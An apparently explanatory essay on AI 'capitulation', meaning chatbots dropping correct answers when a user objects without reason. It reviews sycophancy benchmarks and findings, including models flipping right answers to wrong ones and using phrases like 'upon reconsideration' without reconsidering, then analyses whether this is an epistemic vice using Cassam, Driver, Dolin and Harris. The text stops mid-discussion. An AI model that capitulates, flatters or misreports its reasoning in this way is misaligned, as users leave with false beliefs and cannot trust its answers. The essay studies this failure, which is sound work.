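# AI capitulation as an epistemic vice that harms the user's inquiry

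## What is AI capitulation?

AI capitulation occurs when an AI system gives up a correct or well-supported answer because someone objects to it without giving any reason to doubt it. It is a form of sycophancy, the wider tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate their users. Chatbots built on large language models do this often enough that there is now a research literature on measuring it.

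For example, a user asks a chatbot for the chance of at least one six in four rolls of a fair die. The chatbot answers 1 − (5/6)^4, or about 52%. Each roll misses with probability 5/6, so all four miss with probability (5/6)^4, about 48%, and at least one six turns up the rest of the time. The user replies only, "No, it's 4/6." The chatbot apologises and agrees that the answer is 4/6.

The user leaves with a wrong number, 67% instead of 52%, and a bad method, which is probably worse. The method adds 1/6 for each roll. The sum is the average number of sixes in four rolls, which differs from the chance of seeing at least one because a run with two sixes counts twice. With six rolls, the method would make a six certain, and with seven it would give a probability of 7/6, which is impossible.

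### Updating, politeness and flattery

Changing an answer is warranted updating when the other party has supplied evidence or an argument that justifies the change. Suppose the system had started with 4/6 and the user had pointed out that the same reasoning yields 7/6 for seven rolls, which is more than 1. The system should then change its answer. It should also change its answer if the user replies to the 52% with "I meant exactly one six," because the right figure for that question is about 39%. A user who says only "No, it's 4/6" has given no evidence, argument or clarification.

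Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this difference into a counterfactual test. They keep the content of a conversation fixed, reverse only the user's stated stance, and check whether the output changes. In the dice case, one could rerun the exchange with "No, it's 1/6" in the same flat tone. If the system agrees with that too, its answer depends on the user and no longer on the die.

Even a bare objection is some evidence, though, because people who object are sometimes right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) treats a user's unsupported assertion as weak information and locates the failure in the excess weight the system gives it. Its test for a revision is the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. That seems right, and it means the system in the die example should rerun its calculation, which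 again gives 52%. If the original answer was instead a poorly remembered fact about a minor musician, a confident denial might reasonably lower the system's confidence a little. Capitulation is therefore easiest to identify when the system can derive the answer on the spot.

The same standard complicates measurement. A system that wrongly said 4/6 and switched to the correct 52% only because the user sounded annoyed would have reached the right answer for the same bad reason. Most tests would score that switch as a success because they compare answers with a key.

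The problem is that the system abandoned the correct answer of 52%, not that it apologized. It could have politely said that 4/6 is a natural guess, explained the double counting and stayed at 52%. If it had praised the user's feel for probability but kept its answer, it would have flattered the user without capitulating. A curt "Correct, 4/6" would still be capitulation, even though it doesn't flatter the user.

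In a position paper of May 2026, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for drawing these lines. A response counts as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a user cue. The user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or self-image, openly or by implication. Pushing back on an earlier answer qualifies.
2. There is an alignment shift. The response moves towards the cue, by agreeing with it, building on it or leaving out a correction. A friendly tone alone does not qualify.
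3. There is normative degradation. The shift materially worsens at least one dimension of what they call epistemic integrity, among them factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, calibrated uncertainty, and independence or consistency.

The dice exchange meets all three conditions. When the user argues that a probability of 7/6 is impossible, there is a cue and a shift but no degradation, so that revision doesn't count as capitulation. Li and colleagues classify capitulation as "stance instability", one of four mechanisms in their taxonomy, and explicitly exclude revision in response to better evidence.

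The definition depends almost entirely on its third condition. To apply it, an annotator must already know whether the user's reply was a good reason, which is easy for a die but much harder for disputed medical advice. Li and colleagues describe the support their framework received from a 48-item pilot as preliminary. Their definition also covers more than capitulation, since it doesn't require a factual error or an earlier answer that the system abandons.

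### One word, many measurements

Sources disagree about how sycophantic a given chatbot is. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers published from 2023 to 2026. They sorted the behaviours in those papers by whether the system defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or by subtler means such as framing and omission. The largest group, 44 papers, covers open deference on verifiable matters, which they call factual capitulation. Only one paper covers implicit deference about a user's abilities or character.

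These are different behaviours, and a model that scores well on one may score badly on another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of how systems respond to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of validation and framing in personal advice. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

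Even "factual capitulation" in the review is broader than the dice case, because it includes systems that go along with a mistake in the user's opening message before giving any answer of their own. A system that softens a correct answer a little at each turn, without reversing it in any single reply, falls into a different and much smaller category, though the effect on the user may be the same.

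Different measures of capitulation can rank models differently even within one experiment. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed a question, a committed answer and one scripted line from the user, then compared each replay with a control in which only that line was missing. They ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some user lines asserted the opposite verdict, such as "No, it's 4/6." Others challenged the answer without proposing another, such as "Are you sure?" The models' rankings under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion and by 5 under a hedged challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points under the opinion and 22 under the challenge.

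Those percentages measure changes in models' answers to moral vignettes, for which Huang and Zhang claim no ground truth, so they cannot show how much of the change was capitulation. The control is still necessary because models sometimes change an answer when simply asked again, and counting every changed answer would wrongly attribute all of those changes to the user's objection. The average also combines very different effects. The effect of a mild contrary opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own repeated answers were split than on questions where they all agreed.

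### How often do systems give way?

The usual test has two turns. The experimenter asks questions with known answers, keeps the cases the model gets right, sends an objection, and records the model's reply. The design goes back to the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, in which Laban and colleagues challenged ten models with five wordings of an objection and found that the models' performance dropped.

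Whether a reply counts as capitulation depends on how it is scored. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses another language model to identify the answer each reply finally commits to. A "flip" is a move from a correct answer to a wrong one, a "hold" keeps the correct answer, and a reply that commits to no answer counts as a retraction, which is excluded from the flip rate. The flip rate therefore misses some replies that are capitulation under the definition used here. If the system had told the user "You may be right, I'm not certain," it would have given up its answer of 52% without endorsing 4/6.

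*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test similar to the dice exchange. The user names a wrong answer, says they think it is right, and asks whether the model is sure. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.2-3B went from a right answer to a wrong one in 73.6% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 70.5%, Gemma-3-4B in 49.9% and Qwen3-8B in 17.1%. The models differed most on multi-step numerical problems like the dice question, where the two Llama models lost 91% and 87% of their correct answers, Gemma lost 20%, and Qwen lost 4%. All four are small open-weight models, far behind the frontier, so these figures are weak evidence of how a leading chatbot would respond, but they do show that susceptibility varies between language models.

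*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that, in one Qwen and one Llama model, objections were much more likely to dislodge a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Under pushback, the models abandoned right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When they were wrong and met identical pushback, they reached the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of episodes.

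Stronger models give way less often, but it is still not rare. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers. When users asserted a false counter-claim, models reversed a correct judgment in 13% to 27.5% of trials, and o3, a now-old OpenAI reasoning model, did so in 18%. Huang and Zhang tested newer systems on arithmetic questions alongside their moral vignettes and found a difference that a single flip rate would not show. Under pressure, one model worked the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written work.

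The wording of such replies can also mislead a user. In *Who Flips?* (2026), replies that changed the answer contained roughly six times as many phrases like "you are right" and "upon reconsideration" as replies that kept it. The challenges in that study were actual counterarguments, so some of the changes may have been warranted. But a phrase like "upon reconsideration" is poor evidence that the model reconsidered, and in the dice case it could not have, since recalculating gives 52%.

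### Measuring the pull without a reversal

Yes-or-no counts of reversals miss partial agreement, such as "4/6 is a reasonable way to see it." The Pander Score, introduced in June 2026 (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, *Pander Score*), is meant to capture it. The measure uses 349 propositions in seven domains, from nutrition to historical facts, with about 32 user messages for each, written as if by believers, sceptics or neutral people. Two language models estimate how likely the user seems to think the proposition is and how likely the reply makes it sound. They treat each probability as a fair bet, estimating what someone who sincerely wrote the text would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the proposition is true.

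With v for the user's apparent probability and c for the reply's, the method fits a line for each proposition:

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v) + error

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The intercept α captures the claim's plausibility to the model apart from the user's stance, and the slope β measures how much the reply shifts when the user's stance shifts. The score is the average slope times 100. Suppose a reply to a neutral user would give a claim a 50% probability, and the user now sounds 80% sure of it. With a score of 28, that probability rises to about 60%, and with a score of 70, to about 72%. Filters remove messages that introduce new evidence, so that warranted updating does not inflate the score.

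Results from August 2026 cover 18 models. In conversation, the current flagships ranged from +1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to +28 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at +7 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at +16. Every model deferred more when the user assigned a task that rested on the claim, in cases where the user plainly needed the truth. The flagships then ranged from +17 to +70, with Claude Fable 5 at +19. Similarly, in the die example, a system that would dispute 4/6 in conversation might still write the slide that explains why the answer is 4/6.

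The rankings look more reliable than the magnitudes. Two models wrote the test messages, and in conversation every tested system scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's messages than on the other's, a large gap given a range of 27. The test also has only one turn, so no model commits to an answer and then faces an objection. A low score is therefore an encouraging sign about capitulation, but not a measurement of it. Botas and colleagues add that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

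### Too much weight on the user's word

Models that can do the calculation are commonly thought to agree to 4/6 because training on human approval teaches them to please. Shapira and colleagues think this explanation gives too much weight to the user's role. They tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed this claim to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent authorities or a lookup tool. In some runs the claim came with the question, and in others it followed the model's correct answer, after an "Are you sure?"

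Sources that seemed credible changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. Models followed a source more as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, and when the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the professor. Telling the models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the reply made little difference. An unsupported claim did sway models more when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance, but much of the behaviour looks like a general readiness to accept any claim made in the conversation.

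That readiness also makes a system correctable. In a further comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. The user was right on half of those questions, so neither figure is a capitulation rate. Opus 5 also followed a credible source far less often (27% against 98%). Shapira and colleagues then took two small open models and set to zero 1,000 weights (numerical parameters) chosen for their part in sycophantic replies. Deference to users fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

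Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off in training. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, its rate of yielding fell by 33 points, but the rate at which good evidence corrected its errors fell by around 50. The trade-off may not be inevitable. Bhalla and Gligorić report that prompting models to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero and left them responsive to genuine evidence. However, they measured sycophancy on contested questions with no agreed answer. Either way, a system that never changed its answer would not solve the problem, because a user with a sound argument, like the one who argues from 7/6, should be able to correct it.

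### Whose fault, and whose loss?

Described like this, capitulation resembles gullibility, which philosophers class as an epistemic vice. An epistemic (or intellectual) vice is a criticisable trait, attitude or way of thinking that is bad with respect to knowledge. Dogmatism and closed-mindedness are standard examples. According to the philosopher Quassim Cassam, they are bad because they systematically obstruct knowledge.

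Capitulation resembles gullibility but differs in whom it mainly harms. Gullibility is a self-regarding vice because gullible people mostly harm themselves by believing false things. An other-regarding epistemic vice mainly damages other people's beliefs, as when a tutor lets pupils' mistakes stand to avoid a scene. In the dice case, the system suffers no apparent harm, since it will very likely say 52% again if asked in a new conversation, but the user leaves with the wrong answer, 4/6.

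Perhaps the fault is less a trait of the system than a failure towards a particular person who was relying on it. Testimony, in the philosophical sense, is telling someone something so that they may believe it on the speaker's word, and much of what anyone knows comes from it. The user asked because the answer was not obvious, and the system told them 52%, then took it back and told them something false. Philosophers worked out both accounts of the fault for human beings, and applying either to a machine takes further argument. The experiments show that systems give way and, in part, how, but they leave open what kind of fault this is if the user bears the loss.

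## When is a trait an epistemic vice, and whose knowledge must it obstruct?

In *The Anatomy of Vice*, the opening chapter of his 2019 book *Vices of the Mind*, Cassam defines an epistemic vice as a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that "systematically obstructs the gaining, keeping or ..." and deserves blame or at least some criticism. He calls this account obstructivism. Because the definition leaves open whose knowledge must be obstructed, it is a natural first test for a fault that harms the user.

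Cassam's main example is Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Thomas Ricks's account, which Cassam relies on, General Eric Shinseki argued that pacifying Iraq would take at least 300,000 troops, while Rumsfeld and his deputy insisted on fewer than 40,000. Shinseki knew better and tried to tell Rumsfeld, whose arrogance kept him from listening. Cassam is writing about people, so applying his definition to a chatbot extends it.

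### Traits, attitudes and ways of thinking

For Cassam, a character trait, such as arrogance, is a stable disposition to act, think and feel in certain ways. An attitude, such as prejudice, is a posture towards someone or something. Wishful thinking is a way of thinking, and even people who aren't wishful thinkers by character sometimes do it. He would also count as an epistemic vice any other blameworthy failing that systematically obstructed knowledge, so it matters little whether a chatbot's readiness to give way is best called a trait, an attitude or a habit of reasoning.

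One bad episode doesn't establish a trait. *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World* (Meehan, 2024) retells Cassam's example of the Birmingham Six. The Court of Appeal declared the men's convictions for a 1974 pub bombing unsafe in 1991, after earlier judges had refused to take seriously the claim that police had beaten confessions out of them. One of those judges, Lord Denning, had been notably open-minded in other rulings, so Cassam attributes the closed-mindedness to Denning's thinking about this case and not to his character. Similarly, a single surrender over a die would show only a bad piece of reasoning.

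Some traits require more consistent behaviour than others, a distinction Cassam borrows from the philosopher Mark Alfano. "High-fidelity" traits require near-perfect consistency, so someone who refrains from stealing on only 70% of opportunities isn't honest. "Low-fidelity" traits require much less, and someone who gives to charity 20% of the time may well be charitable. Cassam puts closed-mindedness in the high-fidelity group, but *Exploring Epistemic Vices* (Beatson, Joly Chock and colleagues, 2019), a review of his book, points out that gullibility is an exception. A gullible person need not be gullible all the time. If capitulation is like gullibility in this respect, a model that reverses between an eighth and a quarter of its correct judgments under pressure, as several did in the tests, could have the trait.

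An epistemic vice must deserve criticism. Insomnia makes people inattentive and so keeps them from knowing things, but it isn't a vice, because it isn't a defect of the intellect and nobody deserves criticism for it. Blame is a stronger reaction than criticism, and people deserve it only if they are responsible for the vice, either because their own choices produced it or, more often, because they could now change it. They can deserve criticism even if they aren't responsible. Cassam takes from Heather Battaly, another philosopher of epistemic vice, the case of a young man whom the Taliban indoctrinated and who may have no practical way of becoming less dogmatic. Cassam doesn't blame him but thinks the dogmatism still reflects badly on him as a thinker. One can examine the rest of the definition without deciding whether anything could reflect badly on a chatbot in this sense.

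### From inquiry to knowledge

In *Vice Epistemology* (2016), Cassam described intellectual character vices as traits that impede "effective and responsible inquiry", a phrase from Christopher Hookway. A year later, in *Vice Ontology* (2017), he used the newer wording about gaining, keeping and sharing knowledge. Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, suggests a reason for the change. Responsible inquiry is hard to explain without appealing to the inquirer's intellectual virtue, and a theory that defines vice through inquiry and inquiry through virtue is circular.

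The two versions can lead to different judgments in the die example. Suppose the user distrusts the system's sudden agreement, works through the problem at home and gets 52%. The conversation was useless as inquiry, but the user has the knowledge anyway. That conversation counts against the system more readily under the 2016 wording than under the 2019 wording. Inquiry is still important in the later account, as one of the main ways of gaining knowledge, but it is no longer the standard for deciding whether a trait is a vice.

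The word "systematically" comes from Julia Driver, who defends a consequentialist theory of moral virtue. On her view, a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces more good than not in the actual world. Cruelty is still a vice even if a few cruel people happen to do good, because she judges a trait by its effects on a large scale. Driver judges intellectual traits by the true and false beliefs they produce, while Cassam judges them by their effect on knowledge, which also requires justification. They therefore disagree about a dogmatist who happens to be right most of the time. Driver would not object to this person's dogmatism if it usually leads to true beliefs, but Cassam would, because dogmatically held beliefs are unjustified even when they are true.

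### Three ways to lose knowledge about a die

In *The Anatomy of Vice*, knowing something requires a true belief, enough confidence to rely on it in practical reasoning, and justification for that confidence. A vice can therefore obstruct knowledge by weakening someone's confidence in a belief until they no longer hold it, making their beliefs more likely to be false, or leaving their confidence unjustified. The dice conversation can go wrong in all of these ways.

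Suppose the user says, "No, it's 4/6," and the system replies, "You may be right, I'm not certain." A user who had begun to accept 52% may now have no view. If a friend then offers them an even-money bet on rolling at least one six in four rolls, they won't know whether to take it, though the odds slightly favour them.

In the original exchange, the user ends up with a false belief and can lose money by relying on it. Someone who thinks the chance is 4/6 will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if a six turns up. The ticket is worth about $52, so they lose about $8 per ticket on average.

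Missing justification is harder to notice, since the user may have the right number. The system might have opened with 4/6, and the user, dimly remembering a figure from school, might have replied, "No, it's 52%." If the system agrees at once, the user takes the figure as confirmed, but the system would have agreed to 40% just as readily. Cassam asks for both a rational basis and a reliable method. The user may have a rational basis, if the system has been right before, but seeking confirmation from a source that confirms everything is not a reliable method. If the user's confidence rests on the system's agreement, the user has a true belief but not knowledge.

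### Whose knowledge?

Two vices on Cassam's list look much like capitulation. An underconfident person drops beliefs too readily, including true and well-founded ones. In Cassam's example of gullibility, an intelligence analyst knows that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction but changes his mind when a plainly untrustworthy source tells him the opposite. Both people lose their own knowledge, whereas in the dice case the user loses knowledge.

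Cassam's mention of sharing allows for this. Sharing knowledge involves at least two parties, and he says the vice that blocks it may belong to the one with the knowledge, the one who should receive it, or both. Shinseki failed to get his knowledge across because of Rumsfeld's vice. In other cases, experts are so arrogant that non-experts stop listening to them. Cassam also counts obscurity and long-windedness as minor vices, because they make it hard for other people to understand a speaker or find the time to try. In these cases the audience misses out on knowledge.

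But the same chapter describes epistemic vices as harmful "to their possessor". Cassam relies on this harm in his account of blame, where he treats it as part of the nature of an epistemic vice. He grants that Rumsfeld's vices also hurt other people, mainly through the policies his poor judgement led to.

These remarks are hard to reconcile, because an obscure philosopher may understand their own theory perfectly well. Obscurity may harm the philosopher too, since people ignore the writing, but they ignore it because they can't learn anything from it, and that seems to be what is wrong with it. So it is probably better to read the remark about possessors as a generalisation about typical vices and let the definition stand as written. Meehan reads obstructivism in this broader way, with bad effects that may fall on the individual, other people, groups or the environment.

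On the broader reading, the user's loss counts. The system gave the right answer and then took it back, which is a fairly plain case of obstructing the sharing of knowledge. Objecting that a chatbot has no beliefs, and therefore no knowledge to share, wouldn't settle much, because people gain knowledge from calculators and thermometers, and Cassam's definition also covers obstructing the gaining of knowledge, whoever gains it. The user may well have been closed-minded about 4/6, as Rumsfeld was about troop numbers, but that doesn't excuse the system's response, since Cassam allows for faults on both sides of a conversation.

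### A hundred disputes

Whether giving way *systematically* obstructs knowledge depends partly on what we count, which isn't obvious. Cassam requires vices to obstruct knowledge more often than not, but he also accepts low-fidelity vices, which people display only occasionally. Meehan finds these two positions incompatible as they stand. She proposes counting harms as a share of the occasions on which someone exercises the trait. Cruelty can then be an epistemic vice in someone who is cruel only 30% of the time, if it does epistemic harm on, say, 60% of those occasions.

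The repair is sensible, but it makes the case against capitulation too easy. Capitulation is by definition giving up a correct or well-supported answer, so almost every instance will do harm, and counting them adds no information. It is better to test the disposition to give way whenever a user objects, because a system with that disposition will also give way when the user is right.

In an invented example of 100 disputes, exactly one side is right in each, and users accept whatever answer the system ends on. Ordinary users are right in 20 of the disputes, and users who are experts in the subject are right in 70.

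| False conclusions per 100 disputes | System always gives way | System always stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 80 | 20 |
| Expert users | 30 | 70 |

Real users don't always accept what a firm system tells them. Let p be the share of disputes in which the user is right, and q the chance that a firm answer persuades them. If the system gives way, users keep the view they came with, and a share 1 − p of them are wrong. If it stands firm, the users with false beliefs at the end are the mistaken ones it fails to persuade, (1 − p)(1 − q), plus the correct ones it talks out of a true belief, pq. Giving way therefore adds

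(1 − p) − [(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq] = q(1 − 2p)

to the share of false beliefs. This is positive whenever users are right less than half the time, however persuasive the system is. If firm answers persuade half of all users, firmness leaves 50 false beliefs in either group, which is still better than 80 for ordinary users and still worse than 30 for experts.

So by Driver's standard, always giving way is a vice among ordinary users and a decent trait among experts, although the system behaves identically with both. One response is to give the disposition a single verdict based on the actual mix of disputes. Beatson and colleagues report that Cassam rejects the idea that vices are relative, so he may prefer this. With the figures above, always giving way would then be a vice as long as experts account for fewer than 60% of disputes. But it is strange for a vice to depend on who uses the system,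 since a company could then remove the vice by selling its chatbot only to specialists.

Alternatively, an obstructivist could accept that the disposition is a vice in one setting and not in another. Driver leaves some room for this, since she speaks of traits that systematically produce good "in that context". People make similar judgments when they say that a manner of arguing suits a seminar but not a sickroom. Still, this view seems to judge the system too leniently. The system takes no account of who is objecting, so it does well among experts by luck. Deferring to experts because they are experts would be a different and better disposition.

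Comparing capitulation with stubbornness also makes it look better than it is. Suppose a third system reworks the problem after each objection and ends on the right answer in 90 disputes out of 100, whoever the user is. In 100 disputes with experts, it leaves 10 false conclusions, while always giving way leaves 30. Always giving way still meets a standard of "more good than not", because 70 true conclusions outnumber 30 false ones, so the 20 extra errors make no difference. An obstructivist who wants to count them has to say that a trait obstructs knowledge when it produces less knowledge than some better trait would, and specify which trait that is.

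### Does missing justification change the verdict?

Cassam's account, unlike Driver's, lets us ask how many of the 70 true conclusions in the expert disputes are knowledge. The system itself, if it has beliefs, doesn't seem to know any of them. It adopted each answer because someone objected, and it had no reason to think that the objector was an expert.

An expert user who has worked out the answer already knows it, and keeps that knowledge when the system capitulates. An expert who was unsure, and became confident only because the system agreed, is in the same position as the user who half remembered 52% from school. Neither knows the answer, because the system would have agreed with whatever they said. If more than 20 of the 70 experts rely on the system's agreement in this way, fewer than half of the disputes end with the user knowing the answer, and Cassam has grounds for calling the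 disposition a vice even among experts. He doesn't have those grounds if nearly all of the experts have their own reasons for the answer.

The appeal to justification therefore works best for people who consult a system because they need its opinion. This probably includes most people who ask about a die, but fewer of the specialists who argue with a chatbot about their own field.

### The demon's world

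The problem with expert users is a milder version of an old objection to theories that define intellectual virtue and vice by their effects. The objection goes back to the philosopher James Montmarquet and involves a world that a demon has arranged so that careful, open-minded people mostly end up with false beliefs and closed-minded people mostly with true ones. It seems wrong to conclude that closed-mindedness is a virtue in that world and open-mindedness a vice.

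Driver accepts conclusions of this kind about moral traits, and holds that kindness would be a vice in a world where it did mostly harm on a large scale. Cassam's first reply is similar. He holds that a trait is a vice because of its effects in the actual world, not in imaginary ones. But this doesn't help if the actual world turns out to be the demon's, because people would then have to say that open-mindedness had been a fault all along.

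Cassam's better reply again uses justification. Closed-minded people in the demon's world have true beliefs, but it isn't clear how their confidence could be justified, so closed-mindedness still doesn't give them knowledge. Cassam doubts that there could be a world in which it systematically did. The criticism requirement also helps, although he doesn't use it for this purpose. People whom a demon deceives despite their care don't seem to deserve criticism, so their open-mindedness doesn't become a vice. But Cassam can't count it as a virtue either, since he defines an epistemic virtue as one that systematically produces knowledge, and in that world open-mindedness produces very little. The objection therefore still has some force, though less than it first seems to.

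### Vice without obstruction

Other critics look for vices that obstruct no knowledge in the ordinary world. Dolin starts from an objection that Charlie Crerar raised against Driver. Some people are epistemically self-indulgent and fill their days with celebrity gossip or sports trivia. Trivial truths are easy to come by, so these people may well collect more true beliefs than anyone else, but one can fairly criticise them for neglecting their health or their relationships. Cassam's usual answer about justification doesn't work here, because a trivia addict can use reliable sources and reason well.

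The best reply, which Dolin offers on Cassam's behalf, is that vices obstruct *valuable* knowledge. This amendment seems reasonable, and the knowledge at stake in most versions of the dice case would still qualify, because the user wanted that particular answer. But the obstructivist must then explain which knowledge is valuable.

Dolin thinks the amendment fails for vices that people display when they can do nothing to learn more. One of his examples is an impatient person who fumes about having to wait for information. The anger doesn't delay the information or stop the person from learning it. Another is someone who stops caring about any question once it proves unanswerable. Both seem open to criticism, though neither is losing any knowledge.

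An obstructivist can reply that "systematically" applies to the trait and not to the occasion. Impatient people also abandon difficult books and settle for the first answer they find, so impatience obstructs knowledge on the whole, even though the fuming happens to do no epistemic damage. Similarly, a chatbot does no damage when it gives way to a teacher who knows the answer and is testing the chatbot, but it shows the same disposition that misleads other people. This reply seems adequate for impatience, but it is weaker for the person who loses interest only in unanswerable questions, since a disposition that narrow would never obstruct knowledge. However, it is also less clear that such a person has a vice and not merely a limited taste for wonder.

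Beatson and colleagues propose a different counterexample, in which someone always believes what the evidence favours but with far too much confidence. They argue that this person knows everything they would otherwise have known, so the overconfidence doesn't obstruct their knowledge. Cassam could answer that people don't know something if their confidence in it is misplaced. The disagreement is then about whether knowledge needs a justified belief or a justified degree of confidence. Beatson and colleagues would avoid this dispute by widening obstructivism to cover other goods, such as justified belief and responsible inquiry, which moves the theory back towards Cassam's 2016 version.

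### Obstruction without vice

Dolin's other objection is more troublesome for anyone who wants to call capitulation a vice. He describes people who grew up under domineering know-it-alls and are determined not to become like them. They try to be humble but go too far. Any feeling of confidence reminds them of a parent, priest or boss, so they suppress it, give up old beliefs too easily and are slow to form new ones. Their trait systematically obstructs knowledge, but Dolin doesn't think they deserve blame or even criticism. In his view, they are trying to be good thinkers and need gentle guidance.

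Cassam has a quick answer, since his definition already requires that people deserve criticism for a vice. If these people don't deserve criticism, they don't have a vice, and the case is no counterexample. If they do deserve it, that is because their trait reflects badly on them, as the Taliban recruit's dogmatism does on him.

Dolin anticipates the answer and argues that it gets the order of explanation wrong. Obstructing knowledge is supposed to make a vice bad, and that badness is supposed to be why people with the vice deserve criticism. If two traits obstruct knowledge equally and only one merits criticism, something other than obstruction must explain the difference. The argument is good and undermines Cassam's claim to have explained why these traits are vices, but it doesn't refute the definition, which can still pick out the right traits.

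An obstructivist could also dispute the example. Cassam lists underconfidence as a vice, and many people would mildly criticise a colleague who dropped every correct view at the first sign of disapproval, even if the habit had a sad history. Alexandra Plakias, whom Dolin discusses in a note, agrees that underconfidence can be criticised but blames the person's surroundings.

Dolin also concedes that good intentions don't excuse everyone. A surgeon who keeps botching operations isn't excused by trying hard, because the failures are easy to see and surgeons are supposed to be experts already. Someone whom others consult for answers is more like the surgeon than like the timid child of a know-it-all, at least in the expertise expected of them. A private tendency to capitulate may call for sympathy, but a tutor with the same tendency has taken on responsibility for pupils.

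### Motives instead of effects

Dolin thinks obstructivists leave out motives. On the rival view, motivationalism, vices are bad because of bad or missing motives toward truth and knowledge. This view grew out of a theory of virtue whose best-known defender, Linda Zagzebski, traces every intellectual virtue to a motivation for knowledge, or for "cognitive contact with reality". Motivationalists about vice look for corresponding defects in motivation. Lazy thinkers care too little about the truth, trivia addicts care too much about the wrong truths, and closed-minded people don't want to entertain unfamiliar ones. In Alessandra Tanesini's version, as Meehan summarises it, the motives are self-deceptive and turn people away from epistemic goods.

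Cassam doubts that vices have any such common root. Closed-minded people can be as passionate about knowledge as anyone else. They are typically driven by a desire for a firm answer over confusion, which isn't a bad motive in itself but becomes bad when it gets in the way of knowledge. Some vices don't seem to have a characteristic motive at all. Cassam's *Vice Ontology* gives the example of stupidity in the sense of foolishness, since people aren't motivated to be foolish.

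These arguments count against the claim that every vice needs a bad motive. Dolin observes that they don't count against the weaker claim that a bad motive can be enough. A demagogue who prefers manipulation to truth seems to have a bad intellectual character even if his audiences happen to learn a lot. Dolin suggests that a trait may be a vice because of either its effects or its motives, and some philosophers, including Battaly, already hold a pluralist view of this sort. Crerar (2018), in *Bad Judgement*, finds problems with both the effects-based and the motive-based accounts and proposes a new one.

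Whether capitulation is a vice can depend on whether we judge traits by their effects or their motives. Suppose two human tutors both drop the correct answer of 52% as soon as a pupil objects. One cares more about being liked than about whether her pupils are right. The other had a bullying father and can't bear to sound sure of anything. Their pupils leave with the same wrong number. An obstructivist treats the tutors alike, unless the second one's history exempts him from criticism, while a motivationalist finds a vice only in the first.

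A motivationalist would first have to find something in a chatbot that functions as a motive. The obvious candidate is a drive to please the user, but the private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. Even if the motive were clear, a motivationalist would not count the user's loss as part of what makes the trait a vice. On this view, the tutor who wants to be liked would have the same vice even if her pupils never believed anything she said.

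## Which epistemic vices mainly damage other people's beliefs?

Kawall (2002), in *Other–Regarding Epistemic Virtues*, argued that philosophers' lists of intellectual virtues should describe a good teacher as well as a good student. The lists tend to describe only the student, who is open-minded, careful and persistent, and epistemologists often assume that a person's epistemic goal is to acquire as much knowledge as possible for themselves. Ethicists, by contrast, recognise both self-regarding virtues such as temperance, which mainly benefits the temperate person, and other-regarding virtues such as compassion. Kawall reasoned that people who belong to a community of inquirers need epistemic virtues of both kinds.

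His candidates include honesty, patience, creativity and integrity, which covers an expert's unwillingness to misuse their status. He argued that these traits are epistemic virtues insofar as they tend to produce knowledge for the community and not for their possessor alone. Harris (2022), in *Outward-facing epistemic vice*, finds a similar idea in the "teaching virtues" of Linda Zagzebski's 1996 book *Virtues of the Mind*, which mainly improve what other people know. But Zagzebski also calls knowledge "primarily a self-regarding good" in the same book, and it isn't obvious how the teaching virtues fit with that.

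### Harris's case for outward-facing vices

Kawall and Zagzebski were mainly interested in virtues, and Harris works out what the corresponding vices would be. He starts from the broad idea that epistemic virtues promote, or aim to promote, intellectual flourishing, while epistemic vices promote, or aim to promote, its opposite, which he calls languishing. People languish when their beliefs get worse, and also when they miss a possible improvement. In the dice case, the user's beliefs get worse if they leave believing 4/6, and they miss an improvement if the system's sudden doubt leaves them with no view.

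One could object that this description is shorthand for one that concerns only whether the person with the trait flourishes or languishes. Harris gives three reasons to reject that restriction. First, some moral vices, such as gluttony, mainly harm the person who has them, while others, such as callousness, mainly harm other people. Second, Zagzebski herself says that inventiveness and originality involve a motivation to advance knowledge for humanity in general. The third and most important reason is that neither of the main theories of epistemic virtue seems to support the restriction.

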